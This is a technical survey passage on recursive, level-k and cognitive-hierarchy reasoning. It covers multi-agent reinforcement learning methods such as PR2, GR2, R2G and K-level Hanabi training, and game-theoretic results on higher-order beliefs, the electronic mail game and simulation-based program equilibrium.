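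However, the two players choose at the same time, so Bob can't react to a choice he hasn't seen. If they randomise independently, the true π(a_−i | s, a_i) equals π(a_−i | s), so the new factorisation is the same as the old one and the reaction comes entirely from ρ. The reaction makes more sense as a forecast of learning. If Ann starts to hunt the stag more often, Bob's policy will probably shift later, and PR2 has Ann choose as if it had already shifted.

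The other problem is that ρ assumes Bob wants what Ann wants. Nothing in the loop compares ρ with what Bob actually did. His past actions only help Ann's critic learn the payoffs, and a perfectly accurate critic would still give her a hopeful model of him. In matching pennies, she would expect him to match her coin 88% of the time, when he is trying to avoid it. This does no harm there because the error is the same for heads and tails, but it matters in the game that Wen and colleagues used as a test:

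| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Best responses cycle, as in matching pennies. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option half the time and earn 1.5. PR2's formula gives the row player a value of 2.86 for Up and 1.73 for Down, so the row player should lean towards Up. A column player who noticed this would choose Left, and Up would then earn the row player nothing.

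Wen and colleagues nevertheless report that PR2 settled at the equilibrium, while a simple gradient method circled it. The formula alone doesn't explain this. Their appendix describes a version for small games that counts how often each reaction has followed each action, which would correct ρ with evidence. PR2 also encourages agents to randomise so that they explore. This pulls them towards even odds, which is this game's equilibrium, so a game with an uneven equilibrium would have been a better test.

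PR2's value updates provably converge in symmetric games with a single equilibrium, which must be either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point (where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, as in a zero-sum game). The proof doesn't cover the stag hunt, which has two equilibria.

### PR2's experiments

In the main test, two agents each pick a number from −10 to 10 and share a reward. The reward has a broad hill of height 0 where both pick −5, and a narrow peak of height 10 where both pick 5. The agents start near zero. If one moves to 5 alone, the reward falls from −4.4 to −11.1, so agents who treat each other's behaviour as given go to the lower hill. In self-play (training with a partner that uses the same method), PR2 reached the peak. Of five other methods, one reached it occasionally and the other four never did.

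PR2 lost this advantage when Wen and colleagues paired it with agents that used another method. Two of the four pairings ended on the lower hill, and the other two settled on neither hill. An agent that expects its partner to follow it to the peak does well only if the partner follows.

They also tested PR2 in simulated games where agents move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and PR2 scored best. In three competitive games, it beat every other method except MADDPG, whose critics have access to all the agents' policies during training. PR2 did especially badly in a game where two agents have to keep an opponent from working out which landmark they are heading for. Wen and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG's access to PR2's policy. Modelling the opponent as cooperative could also have contributed.

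### Stacking the steps

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) extended PR2 to any number of levels. In its method, GR2, the levels alternate between the agent and its opponent, down to a level 0 that chooses at random. One variant, GR2-L, follows the level-k model, and the other, GR2-M, follows the Poisson cognitive hierarchy.

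Working through every possible action at every level would take too long, so each level passes only one typical action to the next, and only the top level randomises. The levels also share networks, so the agent's level-1 and level-3 actions come from the same policy network and differ only because it receives a different prediction of the opponent. An extra term in training rewards each level for doing better than the agent's action two levels down. Wen, Yang and Wang found this term made a large difference.

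The opponent network still follows PR2's formula. Wen, Yang and Wang acknowledge that this makes the agent expect others to act in the agent's interest, and they justify the assumption for cooperative games with a shared reward. In the stag hunt above, GR2, PR2 and a method with a theory-of-mind network, which models what the opponent is thinking, all reached the full reward of 4 in self-play. The other methods ended at the worse equilibrium or in between.

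### Why looking ahead can stop the cycling

Wen, Yang and Wang prove that the levels, written out as a sequence of moves, form a game with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response at every point in the game given that player's beliefs, which follow Bayes' rule. The proof doesn't show that training will find the equilibrium.

Another of their proofs does concern training, in games with two players, two options each and a mixed equilibrium. Matching pennies shows how it works. Let x be the amount by which Ann's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for Bob. Ann's expected payoff is 4xy and Bob's is −4xy. If both follow their own gradients, x changes at the rate 4y and y at the rate −4x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate

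2x(4y) + 2y(−4x) = 0,

so the players circle the equilibrium forever.

Now suppose each player responds to where the other will be after a short step of size ζ. Bob's gradient is −4x, so Ann responds to y − 4ζx instead of y, and Bob responds to x + 4ζy instead of x. The squared distance now changes at the rate −32ζ(x² + y²), and the players spiral into the equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the opponent's predicted step follows the opponent's own payoffs, whereas GR2's opponent model follows the agent's payoffs. With GR2's model in matching pennies, Ann expects Bob to move towards matching her and responds to y + 4ζx, while Bob expects Ann to move towards differing and responds to x − 4ζy. The rate becomes +32ζ(x² + y²), and the players spiral outwards. The theorem is therefore good evidence for looking ahead, but not for doing so with GR2's opponent model. GR2-L settled at the equilibrium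 of the Up–Down game, and higher levels got there faster, but GR2 also rewards randomising, so this result is open to the same doubt as PR2's.

### What "level 3" means after training

The best-known GR2 result comes from the guessing game, with ten agents and a target of 0.7 times the average. Each agent's reward depends on how far its guess is from the target, which gives it more to learn from than a prize for the winner alone. All results below are from self-play. The "Level" column is Wen, Yang and Wang's classification. The fourth column gives roughly how many steps of level-k reasoning, starting from 50, would lead to the same guess. In the last column, the target is 1.1 times the average and the equilibrium is 100.

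| Method | Level | Final guess (target 0.7) | Steps from 50 | Final guess (target 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR2-L | 3 | 0.0 | more than 19 | 99.0 |
| GR2-L | 2 | 0.1 | 17 | 94.2 |
| GR2-L | 1 | 0.3 | 14 | 92.2 |
| PR2 | 1 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 64.0 |
| DDPG with theory of mind | 1 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 63.1 |
| Multi-agent soft Q-learning | 0 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 87.5 |
| DDPG with opponent prediction | 0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 61.7 |
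| MADDPG | 0 | 18.1 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| DDPG | 0 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 52.2 |

DDPG is a standard single-agent algorithm, which here treats the other agents as part of the environment.

A person who takes one step from 50 guesses 35. The level-1 GR2 agent guessed 0.3, which would take a person about 14 steps. Even DDPG, which has no model of the other agents, guessed below 35. The agents' guesses are lower because of training. When every agent guesses below the current average, the average falls, and the next round of learning starts from the lower number. At step 400 of a two-player run, for example, a level-3 agent expected its opponent to guess 25.34 and answered 19.98, then expected 20.76 and answered 17.62. The agent still reasoned to level 3, but it no longer started from 50. By the end of the run, both agents guessed 0.

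Nagel's participants showed a mild form of this when their guesses fell. Level 3 in GR2 is therefore closer to the number of steps an agent looks ahead at each stage of learning than to the total number of steps behind its final choice. Training moves agents towards a fixed point at every level, and in this game agents that look further ahead reach it sooner.

Higher levels of reasoning also did not reliably produce better results. Soft Q-learning, at level 0, finished closer to equilibrium than PR2 and the theory-of-mind method in both games. At level 4, GR2-L did not converge. Wen, Yang and Wang attribute this to errors in the opponent model, which the agent uses twice at level 4 but once at levels 2 and 3.

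Closeness to equilibrium is also an odd measure for a method meant to capture bounded rationality. Wen, Yang and Wang warn that always guessing 0 would be unwise against people, who rarely do. They tested GR2 against six other methods in the two-player game, and GR2-M did best. But they plotted the results as learning curves, so the agents seem to have been learning during these matches, which is easier than playing a stranger after training has ended.

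In a two-agent version of cooperative navigation, GR2 did better than the older methods both in self-play and when paired with each of ten other agents. All the methods did worse with unfamiliar partners than in self-play. Wen, Yang and Wang set GR2-M's average level to 1.5 because that value scored best in this same game, so the results probably overstate GR2-M's performance a little.

### Letting opponents follow their own interests

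*Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Isele and colleagues, 2022) replaces the optimistic opponent model. During training, each agent has an additional network, the central actor, which takes the other agents' actions and returns that agent's best reply according to its own critic. The recursion starts with actions from everyone's current policies. Each central actor replies to the others' actions and sends its reply to all the other central actors. One complete exchange adds one level of recursion. Each agent then improves its policy against the others' replies. Training requires access to every agent's reward, but afterwards each agent acts using only its policy.

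Ma and colleagues compared this method, R2G, with PR2 in a zero-sum game. Two agents each pick a number from −1 to 1. One agent's reward is 100 times the product, and the other's is the negative of that. Both should pick zero, because a rival can exploit any other choice. R2G settled on zero, while PR2 moved around chaotically, which Ma and colleagues attribute to PR2's assumption that the opponent shares its interests. Wen and colleagues had used almost the same game to show where the ordinary factorisation fails, but their main experiments with PR2 didn't include it. In the cooperative game with two hills, both methods found the higher one. This independent comparison therefore supports using PR2 in cooperative games but not in competitive ones. The comparison did not include GR2.

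R2G still has agents respond to choices they can't see. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong when a cooperative game has two equally good solutions. In the cooperative version of matching pennies, Ann can settle on heads because she expects Bob to match her, while Bob settles on tails because he expects the same of her. They fail to match even though each has a correct model of how the other would like to respond.

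In the competitive games on the plane, Ma and colleagues tested R2G agents and agents from other methods against the same separately trained opponents, and R2G did better in most of the comparisons. They ran the same kind of test with simulated robots that try to push each other off a platform. R2G did better than every other method with two of the three types of robot, but worse than MADDPG and PR2 with the third. Such matches are a better test of how an agent handles unfamiliar opponents than self-play scores are.

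Ma and colleagues also varied the number of recursion levels. In cooperative navigation, agents with one level did slightly better than those with none, and agents with two did slightly worse than those with none. In the competitive games, agents with zero or one level generally did better than agents with two, but no single number of levels was best in every game. Ma and colleagues argue that one level is usually enough because the policies it starts from already reflect earlier rounds of training. Extra levels let agents look further ahead, but they also add noise because each level builds on randomly sampled actions.

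### Levels as a way to meet strangers

In the methods so far, the bottom of the chain is either a random choice, from which shared networks can drift away, or the agents' current policies, which keep changing. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) kept the bottom fixed and gave each level its own network. Hanabi is a cooperative card game, with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and spend scarce hints to tell each other what to play. Agents trained in self-play score highly but invent private codes that unfamiliar partners can't follow, such as using a hint about colour to mean "discard your oldest card".

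The level-0 agent plays at random, so its actions carry no hidden meaning. A level-1 agent trained with it can rely only on the literal content of the hints. The level-2 agent learns to play with the level-1 agent, and so on up to level 5. In principle, two teams that start from the same random rule should arrive at compatible agents without meeting.

The literal approach, training one level at a time, worked poorly. Cui and colleagues trained each level for 24 hours, then froze it and trained the next. The level-5 agent averaged 22.8 points with the level-4 partner from its own training run, but 17.0 with level-4 partners from other runs. With partners from other runs, it lost all its points in about 20% of games by playing too many wrong cards. Each level had learned the habits of the one partner it trained with, and those habits carried over into the levels trained after it.

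They then trained all five levels at once for 24 hours in total, regularly giving each level the latest version of the one below. The level-5 agent now scored 23.5 with its own level-4 partner and 23.2 with the others. It is hard to build a private code with a partner that keeps changing. Early in training the partner also plays almost at random, so the level above has to rely on the literal content of hints. Cui and colleagues checked this by training a network to infer hidden information from level-1 play. The network did worse when it saw versions of the level-1 agent from throughout training than when it saw only the final one. Biswas and colleagues' nested training in Overcooked had a similar safeguard, because each new level learned with a variety of partners.

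Cui and colleagues also trained a final agent to respond to all the levels at once, with most weight on the top two. They tested the agents with partners from separate runs of the same method (cross-play) and with three kinds of unfamiliar bot. Colour Bot and Rank Bot each prefer one type of hint. Clone Bot imitates human play from about 209,000 online games.

| Training method | Cross-play | Colour Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
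|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| All levels at once | 22.1 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| All levels at once, cognitive hierarchy | 21.4 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| All levels at once, plus final agent | 23.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| Other-Play | 21.8 | 4.1 | – | 8.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning are earlier methods for the same problem. Other-Play requires knowledge of the game's symmetries, such as the interchangeable colours, and Off-Belief Learning requires access to the simulator. The levels require neither, and the final agent had the best score with Clone Bot. But it scored almost seven points less with Clone Bot than in cross-play. Clone Bot is also only a stand-in for people, because it can't adapt to a partner the way a person would.

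The cognitive hierarchy did worse than level-k in every column. Poisson weights can describe a human population well and still make a poor training schedule, because even a level-5 agent spends most of its training with low-level partners. Their hints are less reliable, so the agent learns to give and trust fewer hints.

These levels are closer to the economists' levels than GR2's are, because each has its own network and the lowest level stays fixed. When all the levels train at once, though, level 5 learns to cope with every version of level 4 that appears during training, so it is never simply a best response to the finished level 4. This made it better with agents it had not trained with.

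### Choosing a level during play

An agent with policies for different levels still has to choose one. The obvious rule is to work out the opponent's level and respond one level higher. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a simulated chase, where two pursuers try to catch an evader among buildings that often hide it. The evader plays at one of nine levels, from 0 to 8, and the pursuers have a trained response to each.

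Kalanther and colleagues compared the rule with a selector that learned from reward alone which policy to use at each moment. The selector scored 11.2% higher than the best classifier of the evader's level, and 19.8% higher than a classifier trained in advance on fixed pairings. It often chose a policy meant for a different level. To test whether misjudging the level was the problem, they gave the pursuers the true level partway through the chase. When they did this late enough, pursuers that then switched to the matching response did worse than the selector.

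This is probably because each response is best only from the start of a chase. After other policies have been in control for a while, the pursuers may be in positions that the matching policy wasn't trained on. So even knowing an opponent's level with certainty isn't enough to determine the best move in a game already under way. But all the evaders came from the same hierarchy as the pursuers' policies, and the selector had trained against all nine levels, so the study doesn't show how the selector would handle an opponent outside the hierarchy.

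### Recursion inside the update

Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the levels inside each learning step. If θ_i stands for the settings of agent i's network, η for the step size and J_i for its expected reward, the level-k update is

θ_i^(k) = θ_i + η ∇J_i(θ_i, θ_−i^(k−1)).

At k = 1, the agent responds to the others' current policies. At k = 2, it responds to the policies they would have after a level-1 update, and so on. Every level starts from the current θ_i, so a deeper level changes the direction of the step without adding steps. Reddi and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, the updates converge as k grows. In the limit, each agent's step is the right response to the steps the others take, so the steps together are a fixed point of the update itself.

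In matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, the ordinary update moves the players 7.7% further from equilibrium at each step. The level-2 update moves them 7.0% closer and the limit moves them 7.2% closer, so two levels bring nearly all the benefit. Reddi and colleagues found a similar pattern with neural networks in cooperative StarCraft II battles and on simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints. Two levels gave most of the improvement, while computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of levels. Their level-2 version of MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, matched or beat all the alternatives on 9 of 11 maps in one set of battles. The agents in each team trained together, so these tests don't show how well they would work with unfamiliar partners. Reddi and colleagues left competitive games for later work.

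Standard algorithms such as MAPPO and MADDPG respond to the other agents' current policies but don't account for how those policies are about to change. Reddi and colleagues classify these algorithms as level 1, while Wen, Yang and Wang classify MADDPG as level 0. Neither classification treats MADDPG as explicitly recursive. Among general-purpose MARL algorithms, explicit recursion is still an addition that researchers test against the standard methods. Reddi and colleagues mention self-driving cars as an area that has used reasoning levels more widely, to train cars for traffic with drivers who behave differently.

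Researchers have also begun to use self-play to improve strategic reasoning in language models. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) describes how Kempinski and colleagues had models repeatedly refine their choices in a way that resembles a cognitive hierarchy, and how MARSHAL trains models by reinforcement learning in games against themselves. It objects that such studies examine whether a model plays strategically without isolating how it does so. The same objection applies to GR2's guesses, because an agent that merely follows a falling average for long enough also reaches zero.

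## When more depth approaches equilibrium and when it does not

In the guessing game, GR2's agents finished closer to equilibrium when they reasoned at greater depth. Extra depth doesn't have this effect in every game. The effect depends on the best-response map, the rule that gives a player's best reply to whatever the others do. Level-k reasoning applies this map once per level, so its predictions settle at an equilibrium only if repeating the map leads there.

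### Repeating the best response

Write B(x) for the best response when everyone else does x, and x* for an equilibrium, so that B(x*) = x*. Suppose there is a number q below 1 such that B(x) and B(y) are never further apart than q times the distance between x and y. Taking y = x* shows that each level multiplies the distance from equilibrium by q at most. If the level-0 choice is x₀ and the level-k choice is x_k, then

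|x_k − x*| ≤ q^k |x₀ − x*|.

Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. It can't have two fixed points, because applying the map would leave them as far apart as before. Value iteration converges in I-POMDPs because its update is also a contraction, with γ in place of q.

In a guessing game with many players and a target of 0.7 times the average, the best response is B(x) = 0.7x and the equilibrium is zero. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-10 players guess 1.41 and level-11 players guess 0.99, so it takes 11 steps to come within 1 of equilibrium. With a target of 0.9 times the average, it takes 38 steps.

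*Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2006) uses the example of two firms that choose how much of a good to supply. The price is θ minus their combined supply, where θ measures demand, and production costs nothing. A firm's best supply is half the difference between θ and its rival's supply, so q = 1/2. If θ = 1, each firm supplies one third in equilibrium, and the supplies at successive levels alternate above and below one third as they approach it.

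The table compares these two games with matching pennies and with the two-player stag hunt in which the hare pays 0.4.

| Level | Guess (target 0.7) | Supply (θ = 1) | Matching pennies | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | Ann: heads | random |
| 1 | 35 | 0.5 | Bob: tails | stag |
| 2 | 24.5 | 0.25 | Ann: tails | stag |
| 3 | 17.2 | 0.375 | Bob: heads | stag |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0.313 | Ann: heads | stag |
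| Equilibrium | 0 | 0.333 | even odds | both stag or both hare |

The error bound applies to level-k but not to the cognitive hierarchy. With a target of two thirds and τ = 1.5, guesses in the cognitive hierarchy fall from 33.3 at level 1 to 22.8 at level 4, then level off at 22.3, which is two thirds of the population's average guess. A very deep player in that model knows almost exactly how many people reason to each level, and the best response to a mostly shallow population is well above zero.

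### When the levels cycle or stop at once

In matching pennies, the choices repeat every four levels. The best-response map isn't a contraction, because a tiny change in Ann's belief around one half switches her choice from heads to tails.

Noise can smooth out this jump. A quantal best response moves Ann's probability of heads away from one half by at most λ times as far as Bob's is from one half. With λ = 0.5, levels 1 to 4 show heads with probabilities 0.27, 0.39, 0.56 and 0.53, and the sequence approaches one half. With λ = 2, the players are so sensitive to payoffs that the probabilities keep cycling between about 0.98 and 0.02.

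In coordination games, behaviour usually stops changing after level 1, and the level-0 rule determines which equilibrium the players reach. In the stag hunt above, the players get a payoff of 1 each if level 0 hunts the stag 41% of the time, but 0.4 each if it does so 39% of the time. Adding more levels does not change either payoff.

A map can also lead to an equilibrium without being a contraction. If the target in the guessing game is 1.1 times the average, everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100 are both equilibria. Best responses move away from 0 and, starting from 50, reach the upper limit of 100 at level 8.

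### Orders of belief above the cut-off

Truncation can also leave out beliefs. Suppose the two firms are unsure about demand. Firm 1's best supply is half its expectation of θ, minus half its expectation of firm 2's supply. Firm 2's supply depends in turn on its own expectation of θ and of firm 1's supply. Repeated substitution gives

supply of firm 1 = E₁[θ]/2 − E₁E₂[θ]/4 + E₁E₂E₁[θ]/8 − …,

where E₁E₂[θ] is what firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect. Each order of expectation counts half as much as the one before. If supplies lie between 0 and 1, a modeller who knows the first k orders knows the equilibrium supply to within 1/2^k. Ten orders are enough for an accuracy of 0.001.

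Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general version of this. Suppose that when a player's beliefs about the others' actions change, the player's best response always changes by at most b times as much, where b is less than 1. Then all beliefs above order k together can change the player's equilibrium action by at most a constant times b^k.

In another of Weinstein and Yildiz's examples, each player wants to match θ plus b times the other's action. If b is above 1, higher-order expectations matter more than lower-order ones. An error of 1 in the tenth-order expectation shifts the action by 0.002 if b = 0.5 and by 38 if b = 1.5. In the second case, a modeller would have to know the tenth-order expectation very precisely, and Weinstein and Yildiz doubt that anyone could.

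### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave the best-known example of high-order beliefs changing what players do. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, retells it with two generals, here called Ann and Bob, who must each decide whether to attack a common enemy. The enemy is strong or weak with equal probability. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. A general who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is weak and the other general also attacks, and −2 otherwise.

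Only Ann learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer emails Bob's, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability ε, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each general sees how many messages their own computer sent, but can't tell whether the last one was lost or the reply to it was.

Attacking together would be an equilibrium if the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, meaning that both knew of it, both knew that they both knew, and so on without end. But attacking together is never an equilibrium when they communicate through the emails.

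1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong and she holds back.
2. If Bob's computer has received nothing, either the enemy is strong (probability 0.5) or it is weak and Ann's first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). He therefore thinks the enemy is strong with probability 0.91. Attacking would lose him at least 1.73 on average, so he holds back.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost (0.1) or Bob's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Bob received nothing, and so holds back, is 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. Even if he attacks in the other case, attacking earns her 0.474 − 2 × 0.526 = −0.58. She holds back.
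4. If Bob's computer has received one message, there is again a 0.526 chance that his reply got lost. Ann is then in the position of step 3 and holds back, so he does too.

Every later step repeats this calculation. An early loss is always slightly more likely than a later one, because the later message is sent only if the earlier one arrived. The result holds for any ε above zero. If ε = 0.01 and the enemy is weak, the first 20 messages all arrive with 82% probability, but the generals still never attack.

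Ann and Bob would both gain from a binding agreement that each will attack on learning that the enemy is weak. With ε = 0.1 and a weak enemy, Ann's average payoff would be 0.7 and Bob's 0.9. If the agreement were not binding, Ann would break it whenever she got no reply. Bob would then hold back when his first reply went unanswered, and the same reasoning would repeat for each later message until neither attacked at all.

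A general whose computer has exchanged 20 messages has the same beliefs as one with common knowledge, except at very high orders. This difference would hardly matter in the supply game. Here, attacking is the better choice only if the other general attacks with a probability above two thirds, so a 53% chance that the other holds back is enough to make holding back the best response. The decision to hold back at step 1 therefore carries through the whole chain without weakening.

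### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief gives weight only to actions that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on at every order. To find the rationalizable actions, a modeller deletes every action that is never a best response, then every action that is never a best response to those that remain, and repeats this until no more can be deleted. The remaining actions are those consistent with mutual certainty of rationality. Friedenberg and colleagues credit the idea to Bernheim and Pearce, who published it separately in 1984. Attacking and holding back are both rationalizable when it is common knowledge that the enemy is weak, but only holding back is rationalizable in the email game.

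Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, showed that the email game is one case of a general pattern. They assume that the possible payoffs are rich, meaning that for every action, some conceivable payoffs would make it best whatever the others did. Under this assumption, a slight change in a player's beliefs, for instance only at very high orders, can make any of that player's rationalizable actions the only rationalizable one. That action remains the only one after further small changes.

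The emails make holding back the only option, but a different set of beliefs can make attacking the only option. Suppose that a general who thinks the enemy is defenceless will attack whatever the other general does. At step 1, Bob is certain that the enemy is weak, but thinks there is a 70% chance that Ann takes it to be defenceless. Attacking earns him at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 in expectation, so he attacks. At step 2, Ann is certain that the enemy is weak and that Bob is certain of it too, but thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is at step 1. She attacks for the same reason. At step 20, a general's first 20 orders of belief match common knowledge of a weak enemy, and attacking is still the only rationalizable choice, as it would be if the 70% fell to 68%.

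This is a problem for theories that choose among equilibria. A modeller might predict that the generals will attack because that equilibrium is better for both. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, the only predictions that survive small errors about beliefs are those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, and a modeller can make those without choosing an equilibrium. They reach a similar conclusion in *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* for a modeller who knows only finitely many orders of the players' beliefs. In matching pennies, every choice is rationalizable, so such a modeller can predict almost nothing.

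The theorem is consistent with the error bound. When b is below 1 and each player always has a single best response, only one action is rationalizable for any given beliefs, so there is no second action for distant beliefs to select. The theorem also shows only that the troublesome beliefs are possible, not that real people are likely to have them. Penta (2012) objects in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* that the theorem assumes players have no information about payoffs, which is unnatural in many settings, and works out which predictions are robust when players have some. If both generals were known to have inspected the enemy's camp, for example, neither could suspect the other of thinking it defenceless, and the chain above couldn't start.

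### What changes when players may stop early

Strzalecki keeps the email game's payoffs and messages but gives the generals limited depth. Level 0 always attacks. At level 1, Ann attacks if she knows the enemy is weak, and Bob attacks if he has received at least one message.

Under level-k beliefs, the number of messages Ann's computer must send before she attacks rises with her level. A level-10 Ann attacks after 6 messages, and a level-100 Ann after 51. The required number is finite at every level but grows without limit as k grows, so the prediction approaches Rubinstein's equilibrium, in which nobody attacks.

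In the cognitive hierarchy with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1.5, by contrast, everyone attacks after receiving a single message, whatever their level. Suppose Bob's computer has received one message, and he fears that Ann got no reply and is holding back. If she got no reply, Ann attacks at levels 0, 1 and 2 and holds back only from level 3 upwards. Even at a very high level, Bob gives those higher levels a probability of just 19%. The probability that she got no reply is 0.526, so the chance that she holds back is about 0.526 × 0.19 = 0.10, and Bob attacks. The other cases can be worked through in the same way.

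The two models differ in how players' beliefs about others change with depth. A general attacks if the chance that the other holds back is below one third. In the doubtful cases, the other has a probability of 1/(2 − ε) of being one message behind, where only the deeper players hold back. The general therefore attacks if the probability that the other is one of these deeper players is below (2 − ε)/3, or 63% when ε = 0.1. Strzalecki proves that if players don't become ever more certain of facing someone almost as deep as themselves, there is a number of messages after which every level attacks. This still holds when some generals have no limit on their reasoning, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their own share. Limited depth therefore leads players to attack only if they also expect it of others.

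The result depends on the level-0 rule. If level 0 never attacks, neither does anyone else. If level 0 flips a coin, as in most applications, attacking gives a level-1 general an expected payoff of −0.5, so again nobody above level 0 attacks. With Strzalecki's payoffs, the result requires level 0 to attack more than two thirds of the time, though it also holds if level 0 waits for a fixed number of messages before attacking.

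Strzalecki describes an experiment by Camerer that supports the prediction for inexperienced players. In early rounds, people attacked more often when they had received more messages, and everyone who had received six or more attacked. As they repeated the game, people wanted to see more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. They may have learned that others were more cautious than they had assumed, or they may have thought the game through more deeply. Either way, experience moved them towards the equilibrium in which everyone is worse off.

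Under the structure theorem, cases with several rationalizable actions are fragile, since a small change in beliefs can leave only one. In a direct reply, Heifetz and Kets (2018) show that this is not always true if players allow even a slight chance that someone in the chain of beliefs reasons to a finite depth. Some players then keep several rationalizable actions, and so do players with similar beliefs. Finite depth removes some of the sensitivity to distant beliefs, but it doesn't settle which action the players will choose.

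Another response is to change what counts as a small difference in beliefs. Some theorists define distance so that beliefs after 20 messages are far from common knowledge, because behaviour differs between the two cases. This restores continuity, but it doesn't help a modeller who can't observe the twentieth order of anyone's beliefs.

### Ending a simulation at random

The generals coordinate more easily when neither is sure how deeply the other reasons. Programs can use similar uncertainty to end a simulation. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's code. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

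The earliest solution was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But an extra space in one of them makes both defect. A more natural program simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice, but it never finishes when both players use it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a small change to the simulating program, making it cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result.

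When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, although neither contains the other's exact code.

Suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The copying program then cooperates only when it doesn't simulate, so the defector earns

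5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This beats the 3 from cooperation only if ε is above 1/2.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. If it defects with probability d, the copying program sees a defection in a separate, simulated run and defects with probability m = (1 − ε)d. The two choices are independent, so the deviating player earns

3(1 − d)(1 − m) + 5d(1 − m) + 1dm = 3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

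If ε is at most 1/3, any defection lowers this payoff below 3, but if ε is larger, a small d raises it above 3. At ε = 0.4, for example, defecting one time in six earns 3.017, while defecting every time earns 2.6. Two copying programs are therefore an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3.

Counting the first program, a chain takes 1/ε runs on average, which is 3 runs at ε = 1/3 and 100 at ε = 0.01. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld agreed that a very small ε wastes computation, because the programs repeat the same exchange many times, which yields no new information. But some games require a small ε. If a lone defector got 5.9 instead of 5, for example, ε could be no more than 1/30. Chain length also varies. At ε = 0.1, one chain in eight takes more than 20 runs, so a strict time limit would sometimes interrupt a chain.

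A fixed cut-off has a predictable running time but can be exploited. If both programs use a depth counter that starts at 10, a rival can write a program that defects at 10 and cooperates at any lower value. The copying program's simulation then returns cooperation, so it cooperates in the real game and gets 0. With a random cut-off, the simulated program gets the same input as the real one, so it can't base its move on whether it is being simulated. Oesterheld compares the method to tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with the outright cooperation as the first round. The players in that game likewise never know which round will be the last.

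The random cut-off still has a level-0 rule. If the program defected with probability ε instead of cooperating, two copies would always defect.

Randomizing the depth also avoids the cycle in matching pennies. Suppose Ann's program shows heads with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulation of Bob's, while Bob's shows tails with probability ε and otherwise does the opposite of a simulation of Ann's. At ε = 0.1, Ann shows heads 50.3% of the time and Bob 44.8%. At ε = 0.01, Ann shows heads 50.0% of the time and Bob 49.5%. Each fixed depth gives a definite choice of heads or tails, but a random depth averages over the four-step cycle. For small ε, neither player could gain more than about ε by changing strategy, so the programs come close to an equilibrium that no fixed depth approaches. Reflective oracles, which don't work by simulation, also give consistent answers here.

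### More than two players

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) worked out the limits of simulation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the runs tend to multiply, and the chance that they all eventually finish is only one in nine.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids this and works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where defecting hurts everyone equally. It fails if a player has to know whom to punish, because when Ann sees Bob defect in a simulation, he may only be punishing Carol for an earlier defection.

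Cooper and colleagues solve this by deciding the depth first. Each program gets a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it answers at once. If there are three, it is at time step 3 and runs all the programs at steps 0, 1 and 2, giving them the same list with the first few numbers removed. No chain of runs can then be longer than the original count. The program also sees a whole history of play, so it can tell who defected first. Many of the runs are duplicates, so a program that stores their results finishes in a reasonable average time.

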